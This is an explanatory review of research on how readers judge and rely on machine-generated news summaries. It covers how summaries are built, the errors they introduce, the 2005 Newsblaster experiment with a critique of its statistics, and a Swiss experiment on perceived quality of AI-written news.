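# How readers judge machine-generated news summaries: quality, trust and reading the summary instead of the articles

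## What a machine-generated news summary is, and how readers' reactions are measured

A machine-generated news summary is a short text that software produces from one or more news articles. Often the software gathers a news cluster, a group of articles from different outlets about the same event, and produces a single summary. Columbia University's Newsblaster system was already doing this every day in 2003, as McKeown, Barzilay and colleagues described in *Columbia's Newsblaster*. In July 2025 Google launched such summaries in the United States in Discover, the news feed in its mobile search app. Users now saw an AI-written text beside several publishers' logos instead of a publication's headline, as Waugh (2025) reported in *Google AI summaries start to roll out in Discover in US*. Kagi, a search company, condenses thousands of news feeds into one daily briefing and promises its readers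 "complete understanding" in five minutes.

Publishers worry about losing visits, but researchers have asked more broadly whether readers find the summaries adequate, believe them, read them instead of the articles, and want to know where the text came from and how software made it. Few studies have shown readers a summary of a cluster of articles, so much of the evidence comes from related kinds of text.

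### From many articles to one text

Software first collects articles, often from RSS feeds, which are lists of new items that news sites publish for other programs to read. Kagi notes that some publishers put whole articles in their feeds, while others include only titles or short descriptions. Kagi does not fetch the web pages themselves, so parts of its briefing may be based on very little text.

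The next step is to decide which articles cover the same event. *Real-time News Story Identification* (2025) describes how one media monitoring company does this. A model turns each article into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for articles with similar content. The program compares the articles pair by pair, links the similar ones, looks for densely linked groups and combines groups that belong together. Groups can be narrow or broad. *Hierarchical Level-Wise News Article Clustering via Multilingual Matryoshka Embeddings* (2025) sorts the same articles at three levels (story, topic and theme). A story cluster covers a single event, such as one factory fire, while a topic cluster might cover a city's fire safety and a theme cluster might cover industrial accidents in general.

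An extractive summary consists of sentences that software copies from the cluster of source articles. Most of the systems that Dang reviewed in *Overview of DUC 2005* ranked sentences by relevance and took the best ones, avoiding repetition, until they reached a word limit. A generative summary is one that a language model writes in new words.

Meenan (2026), in *news-tldr.com*, gives an unusually detailed account of a generative system, a personal news site that updates every hour. A small, cheap model extracts the key claims from a cluster of articles, each with a word-for-word quotation, and ordinary code checks that the quotation appears in the article. A larger model drafts a headline and two bullet points from those claims alone. A separate pass then compares every claim in the draft with the quotations. Meenan puts the worst-case cost at $0.20 a day, but admits to not understanding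 the bill.

Last, the software attaches links. On a Discover card, these are small publisher logos (a simple source list) next to a warning that AI wrote the text and can make mistakes (a simple AI disclosure). Such links lead to whole articles, so a reader who doubts one sentence must search the article for the passage behind it. In *Attributable by Construction*, Guan (2026) built a system that ties each summary sentence to the exact source phrases behind it. Annotators needed 9 seconds to verify a claim with this system, compared with 31 seconds with coarser citations. However, they had been assigned to check claims, and Guan acknowledges that the extra computing is worthwhile only where people read a summary to verify it rather than skim it.

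### What copying and rewriting lose

Take three invented articles about one fire.

- A news agency, at noon: "A fire destroyed a furniture warehouse in the port district on Tuesday. Police chief Daniel Okoro said that 12 people had died."
- A national newspaper, in the evening: "Hospitals counted 17 dead. Marta Lind, a union official, said that managers had locked the rear exits."
- A local newspaper, also in the evening: "The owner, Peter Vance, denied that anyone had locked the exits. He said that he had warned the city about the wiring in March."

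An extractive summary might read: "A fire destroyed a furniture warehouse in the port district on Tuesday. Police chief Daniel Okoro said that 12 people had died. He said that he had warned the city about the wiring in March." Every word comes from the articles, but "he" now refers to the police chief, who was not the person who warned the city. The summary also gives only the noon death toll and omits the dispute about the exits.

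A generative summary might run: "A warehouse fire in the port district killed 17 people on Tuesday after managers locked the rear exits." This reads better, but it states a union official's accusation as fact, omits the owner's denial, and gives no sign that police and hospitals reported different death tolls. Perhaps 17 is the later and better count, but the model included it without the call to the police that an editor would make to check.

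Both kinds of damage occur in real output. Zhang, Wan and Bansal (2022), in *Extractive is not Faithful*, had people examine 1,600 extractive summaries that 16 systems made from 100 CNN and Daily Mail articles, and 30% had at least one problem. In 15%, a word such as "he" or "that" had no clear referent, and in 4% it referred to the wrong thing, as with the police chief. One system joined two fragments in a way that suggested more than 200 climbers had died cleaning up rubbish on Mount Everest. Each summary drew on a single article. Combining sentences from several outlets is presumably riskier, since neighbouring sentences may be about different people.

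Hagar, Agustianto and Diakopoulos (2025) call this loss of attribution "attribution drift" in *Not Wrong, But Untrue*. They asked three AI tools questions about 300 documents on the American legal fight over TikTok, and one answer presented a senator's opinion from a hearing as fact. The tools were answering a reporter's questions rather than summarizing news, but the error is the same as in the warehouse example.

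Guan points out that the casualty figures "30 killed" and "47 killed" get very similar embeddings, so software that merges claims by similarity alone can treat them as the same claim. Guan's system therefore uses another model to test whether each claim implies the other. Without that test, the share of correct merges fell from 90% to 71%. Systems that don't merge claims this way also lose disagreements between articles. *Embrace Divergence for Richer Insights* (Huang, Laban and colleagues, 2023) used 245 news stories, with ten articles each, to test whether summaries keep the information on which articles differ. GPT-4's summaries covered under 40% of it. On the same stories, Guan counted how often a summary gave both sides of a conflict and named a source for each. An ordinary language model, asked for a summary with citations, did so for 18% of the conflicts and typically gave a single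 value for the rest, as if the articles agreed. Guan's system did so for 61%.

### Four kinds of text

A study of "AI news" may show its readers any of four things, and results do not carry over freely from one to another.

A cluster summary stands in for several articles whose publishers may disagree, and no single publisher is responsible for it. When a summary stands in for only one article, the reader can see which outlet published the article and may already have an opinion of that outlet. According to 9to5Google, Google planned to pilot AI "article overviews" in Google News with papers such as *The Guardian* and *Der Spiegel*, and these appear to be one-article summaries.

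A full machine-written article is often not based on a longer article that readers could open. In that case, an experimenter can ask readers whether they believe the machine-written article but cannot measure click-through, which is when a reader opens a source article from a link inside or beside a summary.

Chatbots and search engines answer a question the reader has asked. Search engines show their answer, called an AI search summary, above the links on the results page, and newspapers are testing similar summaries on their own sites. Tani (2026), in *New York Times tests out AI-generated search summaries*, reported that the newspaper had given a small share of visitors an AI-powered search page. A reader who looks up the date of an election and finds it in the summary has no reason to click a link. Someone scrolling through Discover hasn't asked a question, and may open an article out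 of curiosity or skip it out of boredom. A low click-through rate under search answers is therefore weak evidence about cluster summaries in a feed.

### Judgements and behaviour

Perceived quality is how readers rate a text, for example on its clarity, credibility or completeness. Perceived adequacy is the narrower judgement that they learned what they needed from the summary. Trust is the belief that a text or its publisher is accurate and fair, whether or not it is. Reliance is using the summary in place of the source articles, a behaviour that researchers either observe or ask people to report.

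These can come apart in several ways. A reader of the generative warehouse summary might well call it adequate, because nobody misses a denial they never knew about. High ratings for style can also sit beside lower ones for content. Liu, Whitehouse and colleagues (2026), in *Summarization is Not Dead Yet*, had crowd workers rate summaries by one human and five recent models without knowing which was which. On a five-point scale, the OpenAI and Anthropic models scored 0.13 to 0.25 points above the human writers for coherence, while the humans led all five models by 0.17 to 0.51 points on informativeness and faithfulness to the source. (The averages cover news clusters together with material as remote as EU law and Chinese fiction, so the gap for news alone could differ.)

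Of these reactions, trust and reliance diverge most easily. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026), a review of 22 experiments on decisions made with AI help, notes that people may have to rely on a system they do not much trust. Students interviewed for *Do We Know What They Know We Know?* (2026) trusted human experts more than AI but relied on AI more, because social barriers kept them from asking the experts. News readers do not face those barriers, but they may rely on a summary they only half believe because they lack the time to read the articles.

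Raees and Papangelis also distinguish reliance from appropriate reliance, which means accepting a system's output when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong. If a study finds that most readers stop at the summary, someone must check the summaries' accuracy to judge whether that reliance is appropriate. Readers are badly placed to do this themselves because the evidence is in the articles they have not opened.

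### Scores from assessors

For decades, summarisation researchers judged quality without asking ordinary readers. The best-known programme to do this was the Document Understanding Conference, a yearly evaluation of summarisation software by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. Dang reports that in 2005 each of 50 topics came with 25 to 50 newspaper articles and a question, such as what American tobacco companies had done to expand overseas in the early 1990s. The articles shared a subject but not necessarily an event, so these sets were looser than news clusters. Software from 31 teams had to condense each set into an answer of at most 250 words. Ten assessors scored every answer from 1 to 5 on five aspects of readability and, separately, on "responsiveness", the amount of information that helped to answer the question.

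The organisers added a deliberately crude system that returned the first 250 words of the most recent article. Among the 32 automatic systems, it ranked first on four of the five readability scores and 29th on responsiveness. Many of those ranks are statistical ties, but the pattern makes sense because the opening of one professional article reads smoothly but answers little of what was asked. Human-written summaries scored higher than every system on responsiveness.

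This worked as a way of ranking software. When other assessors rescored 20 of the topics, individual scores changed but the average ranking of the systems stayed fairly similar, with a correlation of 0.78 (1 would mean an identical order). However, such scores cannot predict readers' behaviour. The assessors had all written their own summaries of the same articles, which took about five hours each, so they knew what a weak answer had left out. They also read every text because that was their job. They had no links to follow, and nobody asked whether they believed what they read.

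ter Hoeve, Kiseleva and de Rijke (2020), in *What Makes a Good and Useful Summary?*, call this kind of test intrinsic, because it examines the summary itself, and contrast it with extrinsic tests, which examine how well people do a task with the summary's help. Extrinsic tests take far more resources, and in their view that explains why researchers run so few.

### Experiments, surveys and browsing records

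Studies with actual readers take three main forms. In a randomised experiment, researchers randomly assign people to different versions of a text, for instance with and without a source list. Because the assignment is random, a clear difference between the groups must come from the version. But the setting is artificial. Participants read the text because someone asked them to, often for money, and many experiments record only whether people say they would read on. *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026) cites controlled studies in which citations raised trust even when the cited material gave weak support. It cautions that such results hold for controlled conditions, while people normally see these cues alongside many other things.

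A survey can reach a whole population and ask about ordinary life. But people misremember what they did, and when asked about "AI summaries", they each picture a different product. They may also imagine more uses for a product than they would have in practice. Ter Hoeve and colleagues asked 82 Dutch university students about ready-made study summaries. Those who recalled using one named an average of 2.57 purposes for it, compared with 3.33 among those who could only imagine one. The second group had only about 14 members, so this is weak evidence, but surveys about new AI features often have to ask the same sort of hypothetical question.

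A browsing record is a log of the pages that people opened, usually from volunteers who let software track them. It shows what they did without relying on their memory, but not why they did it. A person who reads a summary and opens nothing may have felt fully informed, distrusted the summary, or lost interest in the subject, and the log looks the same in all three cases. Tracking software in a desktop browser also misses whatever its owner reads in a phone app. Summaries also aren't assigned at random. If a search engine shows them mainly for simple questions, people would click less on those pages even without a summary, so simply comparing pages with and without one would overstate the summary's effect.

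## The Newsblaster experiment of 2005: do summaries help people who also have the articles?

The assessors at the Document Understanding Conference scored summaries but never had to use them. In the same year, the team behind Newsblaster tested whether summaries helped people write reports. In *Do Summaries Help?*, McKeown, Passonneau and colleagues (2005) gave people about forty news articles, three questions and half an hour, and compared the reports of those who also had summaries with those who did not. The software is long obsolete, but few later studies have, like this one, given readers both cluster summaries and their source articles and recorded which they drew on.

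### Half an hour with forty articles

The four tasks each covered an issue then in the news: the Geneva Accord (an unofficial peace plan for Israel and the Palestinians), the effects of Hurricane Ivan, fighting in the Iraqi city of Najaf, and attacks by Chechen separatists in Russia. For the Geneva task, people had to find out who had taken part in the negotiations, who else had supported them and how, and how Israelis and Palestinians had responded. Their only resource was a web page with four news clusters of about ten articles each. In three of the tasks, two clusters dealt with the issue directly and two only touched on it. Only about half of the articles contained any answers. People could copy or paraphrase sentences from the articles or summaries, but they had to note the source of each fact.

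The page came in four versions.

- **No summary:** a plain list of headlines, with no grouping into clusters.
- **One sentence:** the first sentence of every article, plus one sentence for each cluster, taken from its most typical article.
- **Newsblaster:** an extractive summary of about 200 words for each cluster, with some names rewritten for clarity.
- **Human:** a summary of the same length, by writers whom the researchers had hired through a university job site.

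The 45 participants were native speakers of American English, and 73% were university students. Most got their news mainly from online newspapers. They were paid, with an extra prize for the five best reports. The researchers modelled the task on an exercise for a US defence research programme, and they note that it resembles the daily work of intelligence analysts. Because the participants had a three-part question to answer and a prize to win, they had more reason to open articles than casual news readers do.

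Thirteen people wrote all four reports without summaries (52 reports), and eleven wrote all four with one-sentence summaries (44). The other 21 wrote two reports each, alternating between Newsblaster and human summaries (42). Only about 21 of the 138 reports were therefore written with Newsblaster summaries. These were three separate studies, and McKeown and colleagues do not say that participants were randomly assigned to them. A difference between the Newsblaster reports and the reports without summaries could therefore be due to the summaries or to the people who wrote the reports.

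### The pyramid score

To score the reports, the researchers needed to know which facts were important. They first tried to write ideal reports themselves, but each took two days. So they used the pyramid method, which two of them had published a year earlier, and gave a fact more weight the more participants included it in their reports.

The researchers broke each answer into separate facts. A fact's weight is the number of other people's answers to the same question that contain it. Facts that hardly anyone else mentioned weigh nothing, and neither does a repetition. Stacked by weight, the facts form a pyramid, with a few that almost everybody included at the top and many rarer ones below. An answer's score is the total weight of its facts, divided by the highest total that the same number of facts could have reached:

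$$W = \frac{D}{\mathrm{MAX}}, \qquad \mathrm{MAX} = \sum_{i=j+1}^{n} i\,|T_i| + j\Bigl(X - \sum_{i=j+1}^{n}|T_i|\Bigr)$$

Here *D* is the total weight of the answer's facts and *X* is how many facts it has. $|T_i|$ is the number of facts with weight *i*, *n* is the highest weight, and *j* is the lowest weight in the best possible answer with *X* facts. MAX is the total weight of the *X* heaviest facts.

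The invented warehouse fire can serve as an example. Suppose the question is what happened and who was to blame, and the other participants' answers give these weights:

| Fact | Weight |
|---|---|
| 17 people died | 9 |
| A union official said that managers had locked the exits | 6 |
| The owner denied it | 5 |
| The owner said that he had warned the city about the wiring | 3 |
| The fire was on a Tuesday | 2 |

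One reader writes down four facts: the 17 deaths, the accusation about the exits, the day of the week, and the police chief's name, which nobody else mentioned. These score 9 + 6 + 2 + 0 = 17. The four highest-scoring facts total 9 + 6 + 5 + 3 = 23, so the reader's score is 17/23, or 0.74. Another reader writes only that 17 people died and that a union official accused the managers. That answer gets 15 out of a possible 15, even though it omits the owner's denial.

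So the pyramid score rewards choosing the facts that other people chose. It doesn't measure completeness or accuracy. If several participants had copied the same mistake from a summary, it would have gained weight just as a correct fact would.

Differences in length also made the reports hard to compare. The researchers had not told participants how much to write, and the reports ran from 102 to 1,525 words. To keep the long ones from distorting the results, the researchers cut every report off at eight facts, which shortened about a quarter of them. This was sensible, but it hid one of the likelier benefits of a summary, because participants who used the time they saved to find more than eight facts got no credit for the extra ones.

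### How clear is "clearly yes"?

| | No summary | One sentence | Newsblaster | Human |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pyramid score, all four tasks | 0.393 | 0.398 | 0.438 | 0.439 |
| Pyramid score without the Geneva task | 0.335 | 0.376 | 0.427 | 0.403 |
| Perceived adequacy, from 1 to 5 | – | 3.16 | 3.29 | 3.43 |
| Found the summaries more helpful than the articles | – | 5% | 24% | 43% |
| Citations that pointed to a summary | – | 8% | 17% | 27% |

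With all four tasks combined, the scores rise from left to right, but the differences are not statistically significant (p = 0.376). If the summaries had made no difference, more than a third of such experiments would still produce gaps at least this large.

McKeown and colleagues then dropped the Geneva task from the analysis. One participant had complained that hardly any of its articles were relevant, and the researchers noticed that its clusters contained more editorials and less hard news than those about Hurricane Ivan. Without Geneva, the overall difference came close to significance (p = 0.061, against the usual threshold of 0.05). They also compared the versions in pairs, using a correction that requires stronger evidence from each comparison when there are several. Only the difference between Newsblaster and no summary was significant.

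The researchers rejected the Geneva task, which may well have been a bad one, after they had scored the reports, and leaving it out made a large difference. The people without summaries each wrote all four reports, and averaged 0.393 across the four tasks but only 0.335 without Geneva. They must therefore have scored about 0.56 on Geneva, far above their average elsewhere. By the same arithmetic, people with one-sentence summaries scored about 0.46. Those without summaries could have scored well even if they found the task hard, because when few articles contain any answers, most people end up with the same few facts, and reports that agree get higher pyramid scores.

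The figure of 0.061 is probably also too favourable. The analysis compared the variation between the four versions with the variation left among single answers after allowing for differences between writers. But different people used the Newsblaster page and the page without summaries, so it would be better to compare the variation between versions with the variation between people. In the published analysis, the mean square, a standard measure of variation, is 0.1016 for the versions and 0.1022 for the writers. Chance alone would tend to produce a ratio of about one, as here. This is only a rough check, because 21 of the people used two versions. The choice of task and of question had much stronger effects than the summaries, with p-values of around one in a million.

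The layout also differed, because people without summaries saw a single list of headlines while everyone else saw articles grouped by event. If somebody with the Newsblaster page wrote a better report about Najaf, the grouping may have been the reason, since it lets a reader skip a whole cluster of irrelevant articles. To separate the effect of the summaries from that of the grouping, the experiment needed a fifth page with grouped articles but no summaries.

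McKeown and colleagues answer the question in their title with "clearly yes", but something like "probably, on some tasks" would fit the numbers better. Newsblaster reports scored 11% higher than reports without summaries across all four tasks, and 27% higher when one task was excluded. Gains of that size would be worthwhile, and the data don't rule them out. But the experiment was too small to establish them, and its only significant comparison depends on excluding that task.

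Reports written with Newsblaster's summaries, which were made of sentences pasted together, scored about the same as reports written with human summaries. Perhaps the quality of a summary matters less when readers also have the articles, though with so few reports the experiment could easily have missed a moderate difference. Raters who only compare texts do see a difference, even with today's models. In the blind comparison by Liu and colleagues, people ranked the human summary above the model's 66% to 90% of the time, depending on the model. Those rankings are weak evidence of how much worse readers would do with the model's summary if they had a task to complete and the articles at hand.

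### Partial reliance

The experiment is more informative about reliance than about quality. After each task, people rated their experience on a five-point scale, from the summaries containing nothing useful about the topic to "told me everything I needed to know for the reports". This is close to a pure measure of perceived adequacy. The averages were all a little above the middle, at 3.16 for one sentence, 3.29 for Newsblaster and 3.43 for human summaries, with no significant differences. It is odd that a careful 200-word summary by a human writer seemed hardly more adequate than a single sentence. The most likely explanation is that the questions were too detailed for any short text. A 200-word summary can't cover the participants in a negotiation, its supporters and the reactions on both sides as well as the rest of the news.

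Answers to other questions differed more between the versions. The share of responses that rated the summaries more helpful than the articles was 5% for one-sentence summaries, 24% for Newsblaster and 43% for human summaries. But twice as many of the responses for Newsblaster (48%) rated the articles more helpful.

The citations follow the same pattern. With Newsblaster summaries, 17% of the citations pointed to a summary and 83% to an article. With human summaries, 27% pointed to a summary. The increase from one sentence to Newsblaster summaries is statistically significant (p = 0.0057), but the increase from Newsblaster to human summaries is not (p = 0.13). Part of the first increase is due to length, since a 200-word summary contains more to copy than one sentence does. Still, 17% is a large share for four Newsblaster summaries that totalled only about 800 words, compared with forty articles.

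People relied partly on the summaries, taking some facts from them and going to the articles for the rest. The citations may understate how much the summaries helped. McKeown and colleagues had expected summaries both to supply facts and to lead people to the right articles. Someone who learned from a summary that one cluster was about the Palestinian response, opened an article there and copied a sentence would have cited the article.

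"Do Summaries Help?" also concludes that people with fuller summaries read fewer articles, but the evidence is thin. The paper doesn't report how many articles people opened, and the relevant survey question asked whether they had read more than they needed to. Answers averaged 2.83 without summaries and 3.10 with either Newsblaster or human summaries, on a scale where 5 meant reading only what was necessary. Neither kind of summary had a statistically significant advantage over no summaries, though the human ones came closest, at p = 0.09.

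The page design also makes the citations harder to interpret. The one-sentence version listed the articles on the same page as the summaries. In the Newsblaster and human versions, people had to click on a cluster's title to see its articles, and then they saw only headlines, without the opening sentences that the other group had. With only 30 minutes, people may have copied from the summary to avoid the extra click. Users of the one-sentence page apparently found it pleasant to use, and they were the most likely to feel that they had enough time, with an average of 3.91 out of 5, compared with 3.38 for Newsblaster and 2.43 for no summaries.

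The survey asked participants about difficulty, time, usefulness and how the experience compared with ordinary web search, but not about accuracy, fairness or whether they trusted what they read. So the 83% of citations that went to articles could mean that people doubted the summaries, that the summaries lacked details they needed, or that people preferred to cite an original when Newsblaster had only copied it. One survey question used the term "automatic summaries" and apparently went to everyone who had seen a summary, including those whose summaries a person had written.

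The researchers paid these participants to look for information, so the results cannot predict how often readers click through from today's search pages, which they can leave at any moment.

### Taking the articles away

Everyone in the 2005 experiment could open the articles. Pu, Gao and Wan (2024) tested what happens when readers have only the summary in *Is Summary Useful or Not?* They gave 20 students either a news article or a summary of that one article, never both. They report that the students were aged 22 to 26 and were reading in their second language. People wrote some of the summaries, and eight systems produced the rest. Two of those systems copied sentences, and the others were language models from 2022 or earlier, so the scores are now out of date.

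For one task, the researchers wrote four questions about each of 100 articles. Students with the full article answered 51% exactly right and took 212 seconds. Those with machine-generated summaries took under 90 seconds but got only about 24% exactly right. Exact matching counts a correct answer in different words as wrong, but a more lenient measure of overlapping words also fell, from 0.68 to 0.32. The summaries were only three or four sentences long, which leaves out most of an article. Human summaries did no better than the best software, with their readers getting 27% exactly right, compared with 31% for readers of summaries from BRIO, one of the language models.

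When the researchers based the questions on the human summary instead of the article, the ranking reversed. Readers of that summary got 54% exactly right, compared with 32% for people with the full article, who spent three times as long. The article readers had more text to search, the website had disabled the search function, and they had to guess which of several details a question referred to. The outcome of such a test therefore depends heavily on who writes the questions.

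The other tasks required an overall impression. Students chose subject tags for *New York Times* articles. They were right 88% of the time with the full text and 89% with machine-generated summaries, and they took less than half as long with the summaries. When they judged how similar two news articles were, summaries from three of the eight systems led to better judgements than the full articles did, and summaries from the other five led to worse ones.

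So a short summary was good enough for working out what an article was about, but poor for answering particular questions about it. This helps explain the citations in 2005, when the Newsblaster participants had particular questions to answer and took about five in six of their facts from the articles.

### Experiments with newer models

Developers of summary tools still tend to ask users for their opinions instead of measuring how well the summaries help them with a task. *PolicyStory* (Dar, Singh and Sen, 2025) describes a website that groups Indian news articles about the national budget and the farmers' protests by topic and uses a small language model to summarise each group. Users praised its clarity. Its longer summaries are written as stories, and in one about defence spending, a senior official in a conference room runs a finger along the figures and mutters a sum of money. It seems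 very unlikely that any newspaper reported this. A reader could find the passage clear and still come away with a false idea of what the source articles contained, and asking about clarity would not reveal the problem.

Some recent experiments do measure performance, each covering part of what the Newsblaster team tried to do at once. The *Wall Street Journal* now prints AI summaries with some of its articles, so its readers have both texts, as the readers of 2005 did, though each summary covers only one article. Tony Cho, Allen Huang and two colleagues tested the effect of AI summaries in a working paper on financial news. LeCompte's *Effects of AI-generated Financial News Summaries* describes the experiment, in which business school students read randomly assigned articles with or without a summary. *New Harvard Business School Research Takes Aim at Some of AI's Biggest Assumptions* (Poets&Quants,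 2026) reports results suggesting that the summaries improved comprehension and recall of the full articles and drew readers' attention to the points they highlighted. If that holds, a summary can help people who go on to read the article, but it also draws their attention away from whatever it omits, which in the warehouse example would be the owner's denial.

The 2005 experiment could not measure recall, because people could paste facts into a report without remembering them. Later studies outside the news have tested what people retain, with mixed results. Karell, Shu and colleagues (2025), in *Generating the Past*, found that people who read AI summaries of historical events did better on factual tests than people who read blog posts by experts or Wikipedia articles. But Hedrih (2026), in *Learning from AI summaries leads to shallower knowledge than web search*, describes experiments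 in which people who had learned about a topic from AI summaries wrote sparser and less original advice about it than people who had searched the web. According to Dataconomy, the same thing happened when everyone used Google and the only difference was whether they saw ordinary links or an AI search summary. Other readers also found the advice based on AI summaries less helpful.

These findings may be compatible. Readers can do well on a factual test if they have read a few important facts in clear prose. To write advice, they draw on everything they picked up, including details that a summary would have left out. Very short texts may not teach readers enough even for a factual test. In *KnowledgeGain* (2026), people answered the same questions before and after reading about a piece of scientific research. Their scores improved most with professional news articles and least with promotional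 posts on X. Since the posts were not machine-generated summaries, this is evidence about the effect of missing detail rather than of AI.

Xu, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested layout separately in *Spatial Visual Analytics for Multi-Document Summary Verification*. They gave 18 people a summary of 60 news articles along with the articles. Each collection mixed two subjects, such as crime and sport, so it was much broader than a news cluster. Each person tried three screens, with a different collection each time. The screens differed only in how they arranged the articles, and all had the same summary panel with links to supporting passages. With the articles in a plain sequence, people got an average of 6.33 of 10 questions right in 12.25 minutes. With the articles arranged by the parts of the summary they supported, people got 8.61 right in 8.24 minutes. Placing similar articles near each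 other led to equally accurate answers but took 10.68 minutes.

A better arrangement of the source articles raised accuracy by 36% without any change in the kind of summary. The tasks were very different from those of 2005, so the percentages aren't directly comparable, but an effect this large makes it harder to credit Newsblaster's summaries with an advantage that could also have come from its grouping of articles. Most of the gain came from questions such as which topics the articles covered and how many articles covered each, where people could nearly read the answers off a well-arranged screen. The arrangement made little difference when people had to find a claim in the summary that the articles contradicted or failed to support. When people had to pick out the articles behind a given sentence, the summary-based arrangement made them more confident but no more accurate. Every screen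 included a summary, so the experiment cannot show whether having one helps.

Access to the articles should also help most with finding false claims, which the 2005 experiment did not test. In *To Believe or Not To Believe*, Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026) had people check AI answers to set questions about three science news articles, such as where a study took place and what it found. The model's own answers were all correct, so the researchers had it write plausible wrong ones, which made up about 30% of the answers people saw. Some participants had the full article, some the three most relevant paragraphs, and some an explanation written by a language model. The paragraphs and the explanations both made checking faster. People with the paragraphs judged the answers about as well as those with the whole article, but people with the AI explanations accepted more of the wrong answers.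 Irons and colleagues suggest that sending people to the full article may still work best for complicated answers.

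## A Swiss experiment on quality and willingness to read

Irons and colleagues could count the wrong answers that their readers accepted, but most experiments on machine-written news ask readers to rate a text on a scale. Someone who knows that a machine wrote an article may mark it down for that reason alone. Gilardi, Di Lorenzo and colleagues (2026), in *Quality Perceptions and Intended Engagement in Response to AI-Generated and AI-Assisted News*, avoided this problem by having people in Switzerland rate news texts before telling them who or what had written them. The texts were the openings of news articles, so the results bear only indirectly on summaries of news clusters.

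### Ratings first, authorship afterwards

In May 2024 the researchers recruited 599 adults in German-speaking Switzerland through a survey company, with quotas for age and gender. They took ten articles on Swiss politics from the website of SRF, the public broadcaster, and used ChatGPT to make two more versions of each. For the "AI-assisted" version, they pasted in the whole article and asked for a 300-word article that kept all of its information. For the "AI-generated" version, they gave it only the headline and any introductory lines, and asked for 300 words on the subject.

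Each participant read two texts of one randomly assigned kind, both cut off at 150 words with a "continue reading" marker. After each text they answered a simple question about its content and said how well each of 13 adjectives described it, from 1 ("do not agree at all") to 5 ("fully agree"). The researchers combined the adjectives into three scores:

- **Expertise:** clear, coherent, comprehensive, concise, well written.
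- **Readability:** boring, enjoyable, interesting, lively, pleasing.
- **Credibility:** biased, fair, objective.

These labels are broader than what the adjectives measure. "Expertise" is mostly about good writing, and none of the credibility items is about whether the text is true.

Participants then learned for the first time how their texts had been produced, including the group with the original articles, who were told that journalists had written them. Everyone saw their texts again and said, on the same kind of scale, whether they would continue reading and whether they would read news "completely written by AI" in future. The table gives the differences from the group that read the journalists' articles, adjusted for age, gender, education and political views, with standard errors in brackets.

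| | AI-assisted | AI-generated |
|---|---|---|
| Expertise | +0.05 (0.07) | +0.07 (0.07) |
| Readability | 0.00 (0.07) | +0.05 (0.07) |
| Credibility | −0.02 (0.06) | −0.01 (0.06) |
| Would continue reading | +0.56 (0.12) | +0.69 (0.13) |
| Would read AI-written news in future | 0.00 (0.12) | +0.17 (0.13) |

Gilardi and colleagues preregistered the experiment, recording their predictions and planned analyses before collecting any data. They expected both kinds of AI text to score lower than the journalists' articles on all three measures of quality, but neither did. The average expertise score, for example, was 3.56 for the journalists' articles, 3.63 for the AI-assisted ones and 3.62 for the AI-generated ones.

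Readers found the AI-generated texts as fair and objective as the originals. This is the most striking result because ChatGPT had only a headline and perhaps a few introductory lines, so the rest of the story did not come from the SRF article. Readers had nothing to compare the texts with, and a well-written paragraph about Swiss politics looks much the same whether or not anyone reported the facts in it.

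### Testing for equivalence

An ordinary significance test cannot show that two kinds of text are equally good. It checks whether the data contradict the assumption of no difference, and in a small or noisy experiment they rarely will. The 2005 comparison of Newsblaster's summaries with human ones had this weakness. An equivalence test assumes instead that the texts differ by at least some amount that matters, and treats them as equivalent only if the data contradict that assumption.

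To run one, researchers choose a margin, Δ, and treat any smaller difference as unimportant. Let *d* be the observed difference and *SE* its standard error, which measures how much *d* would typically vary if they repeated the experiment with other people. The texts count as equivalent if

$$d - 1.645\,SE > -\Delta \quad\text{and}\quad d + 1.645\,SE < \Delta$$

The number 1.645 corresponds to a 5% risk of error in each of the two comparisons. The two limits form a 90% confidence interval around *d*, and the whole interval has to fit inside the margin.

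Gilardi and colleagues tested for equivalence with a margin of 0.2 points. For the expertise of the AI-generated texts, *d* is 0.073 and *SE* is 0.069, which gives an interval from −0.04 to 0.19, just inside the margin. The intervals for the other five quality comparisons are further inside it. By this test, readers rated the three kinds of text as equivalent in expertise, readability and credibility.

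Whether a difference of 0.2 points is unimportant is debatable. People's quality scores had a standard deviation of only about 0.6 points, so the margin is roughly a third of that spread. Liu and colleagues reported that language models scored 0.13 to 0.25 points higher than human writers on coherence, also on a five-point scale, and some of those differences would fit inside this margin. The preregistered plan mentions only ordinary tests, so the researchers apparently added the equivalence test, and chose its margin, later. But the margin hardly affects the main point, because the researchers had predicted that readers would rate the AI texts lower, and none of the six intervals extends more than about 0.12 points in that direction.

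The equivalence test for willingness to read AI-written news in future did not pass. People who had read AI-assisted texts differed from the control group by only 0.003 points, but the standard error was 0.122, so the interval ran from −0.198 to 0.204 and exceeded the 0.2 margin by 0.004. With a standard error that large, even a difference of zero would have failed the test.

The experiment found no significant change in future willingness, but the sample was too small to show that there was none. Answers about willingness varied nearly twice as much as the quality scores, while the margin stayed the same. According to the plan, 200 people per group would be enough to detect an effect of 0.15 standard deviations, but the usual formula gives about 700. For people who had read AI-generated texts, the interval runs from −0.04 to 0.38, which is consistent with a modest rise in willingness.

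### Why people wanted to read on

The large effect was on willingness to continue reading, which averaged 2.48 among people who had read journalists' articles, 3.08 for AI-assisted texts and 3.18 for AI-generated ones. Gilardi and colleagues had expected people to lose interest on learning that AI was involved. Both AI groups scored 0.5 to 0.6 standard deviations higher than those who read journalists' articles, a big difference for an experiment of this kind, although 3.18 is still close to the middle of the scale.

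The researchers think curiosity made people want to read on. Someone who has just learned that ChatGPT wrote a passable article about Swiss politics may want to see how it continues, whereas learning that a journalist wrote the news is no surprise. The researchers also say some people may have wanted to continue out of scepticism, perhaps to look for mistakes. They suspect the interest is temporary, because willingness to read AI-written news in future did not rise with it. That willingness averaged below 2.5 in every group. A 30-year difference in age went with a drop of about half a point, more than any effect of having read the texts.

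Curiosity is a plausible explanation, but the experiment did not measure how long it lasted, because people answered both questions in one sitting. The questions were also about different things. A reader might want the rest of one article without wanting all their news from a machine, and that preference could be quite stable. The reported question about future news also fit the AI-assisted group poorly, since it was about news written entirely by AI.

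Another gap in the design is that all participants learned who had written their text before they said whether they would read on. The researchers therefore compared people who knew they had read AI texts with people who knew they had read journalists' articles. The difference could come from the texts themselves rather than from knowing who wrote them, for instance if the AI versions happened to break off at more intriguing points. The equal readability scores, which include ratings of how interesting the texts were, make this unlikely but don't exclude it.

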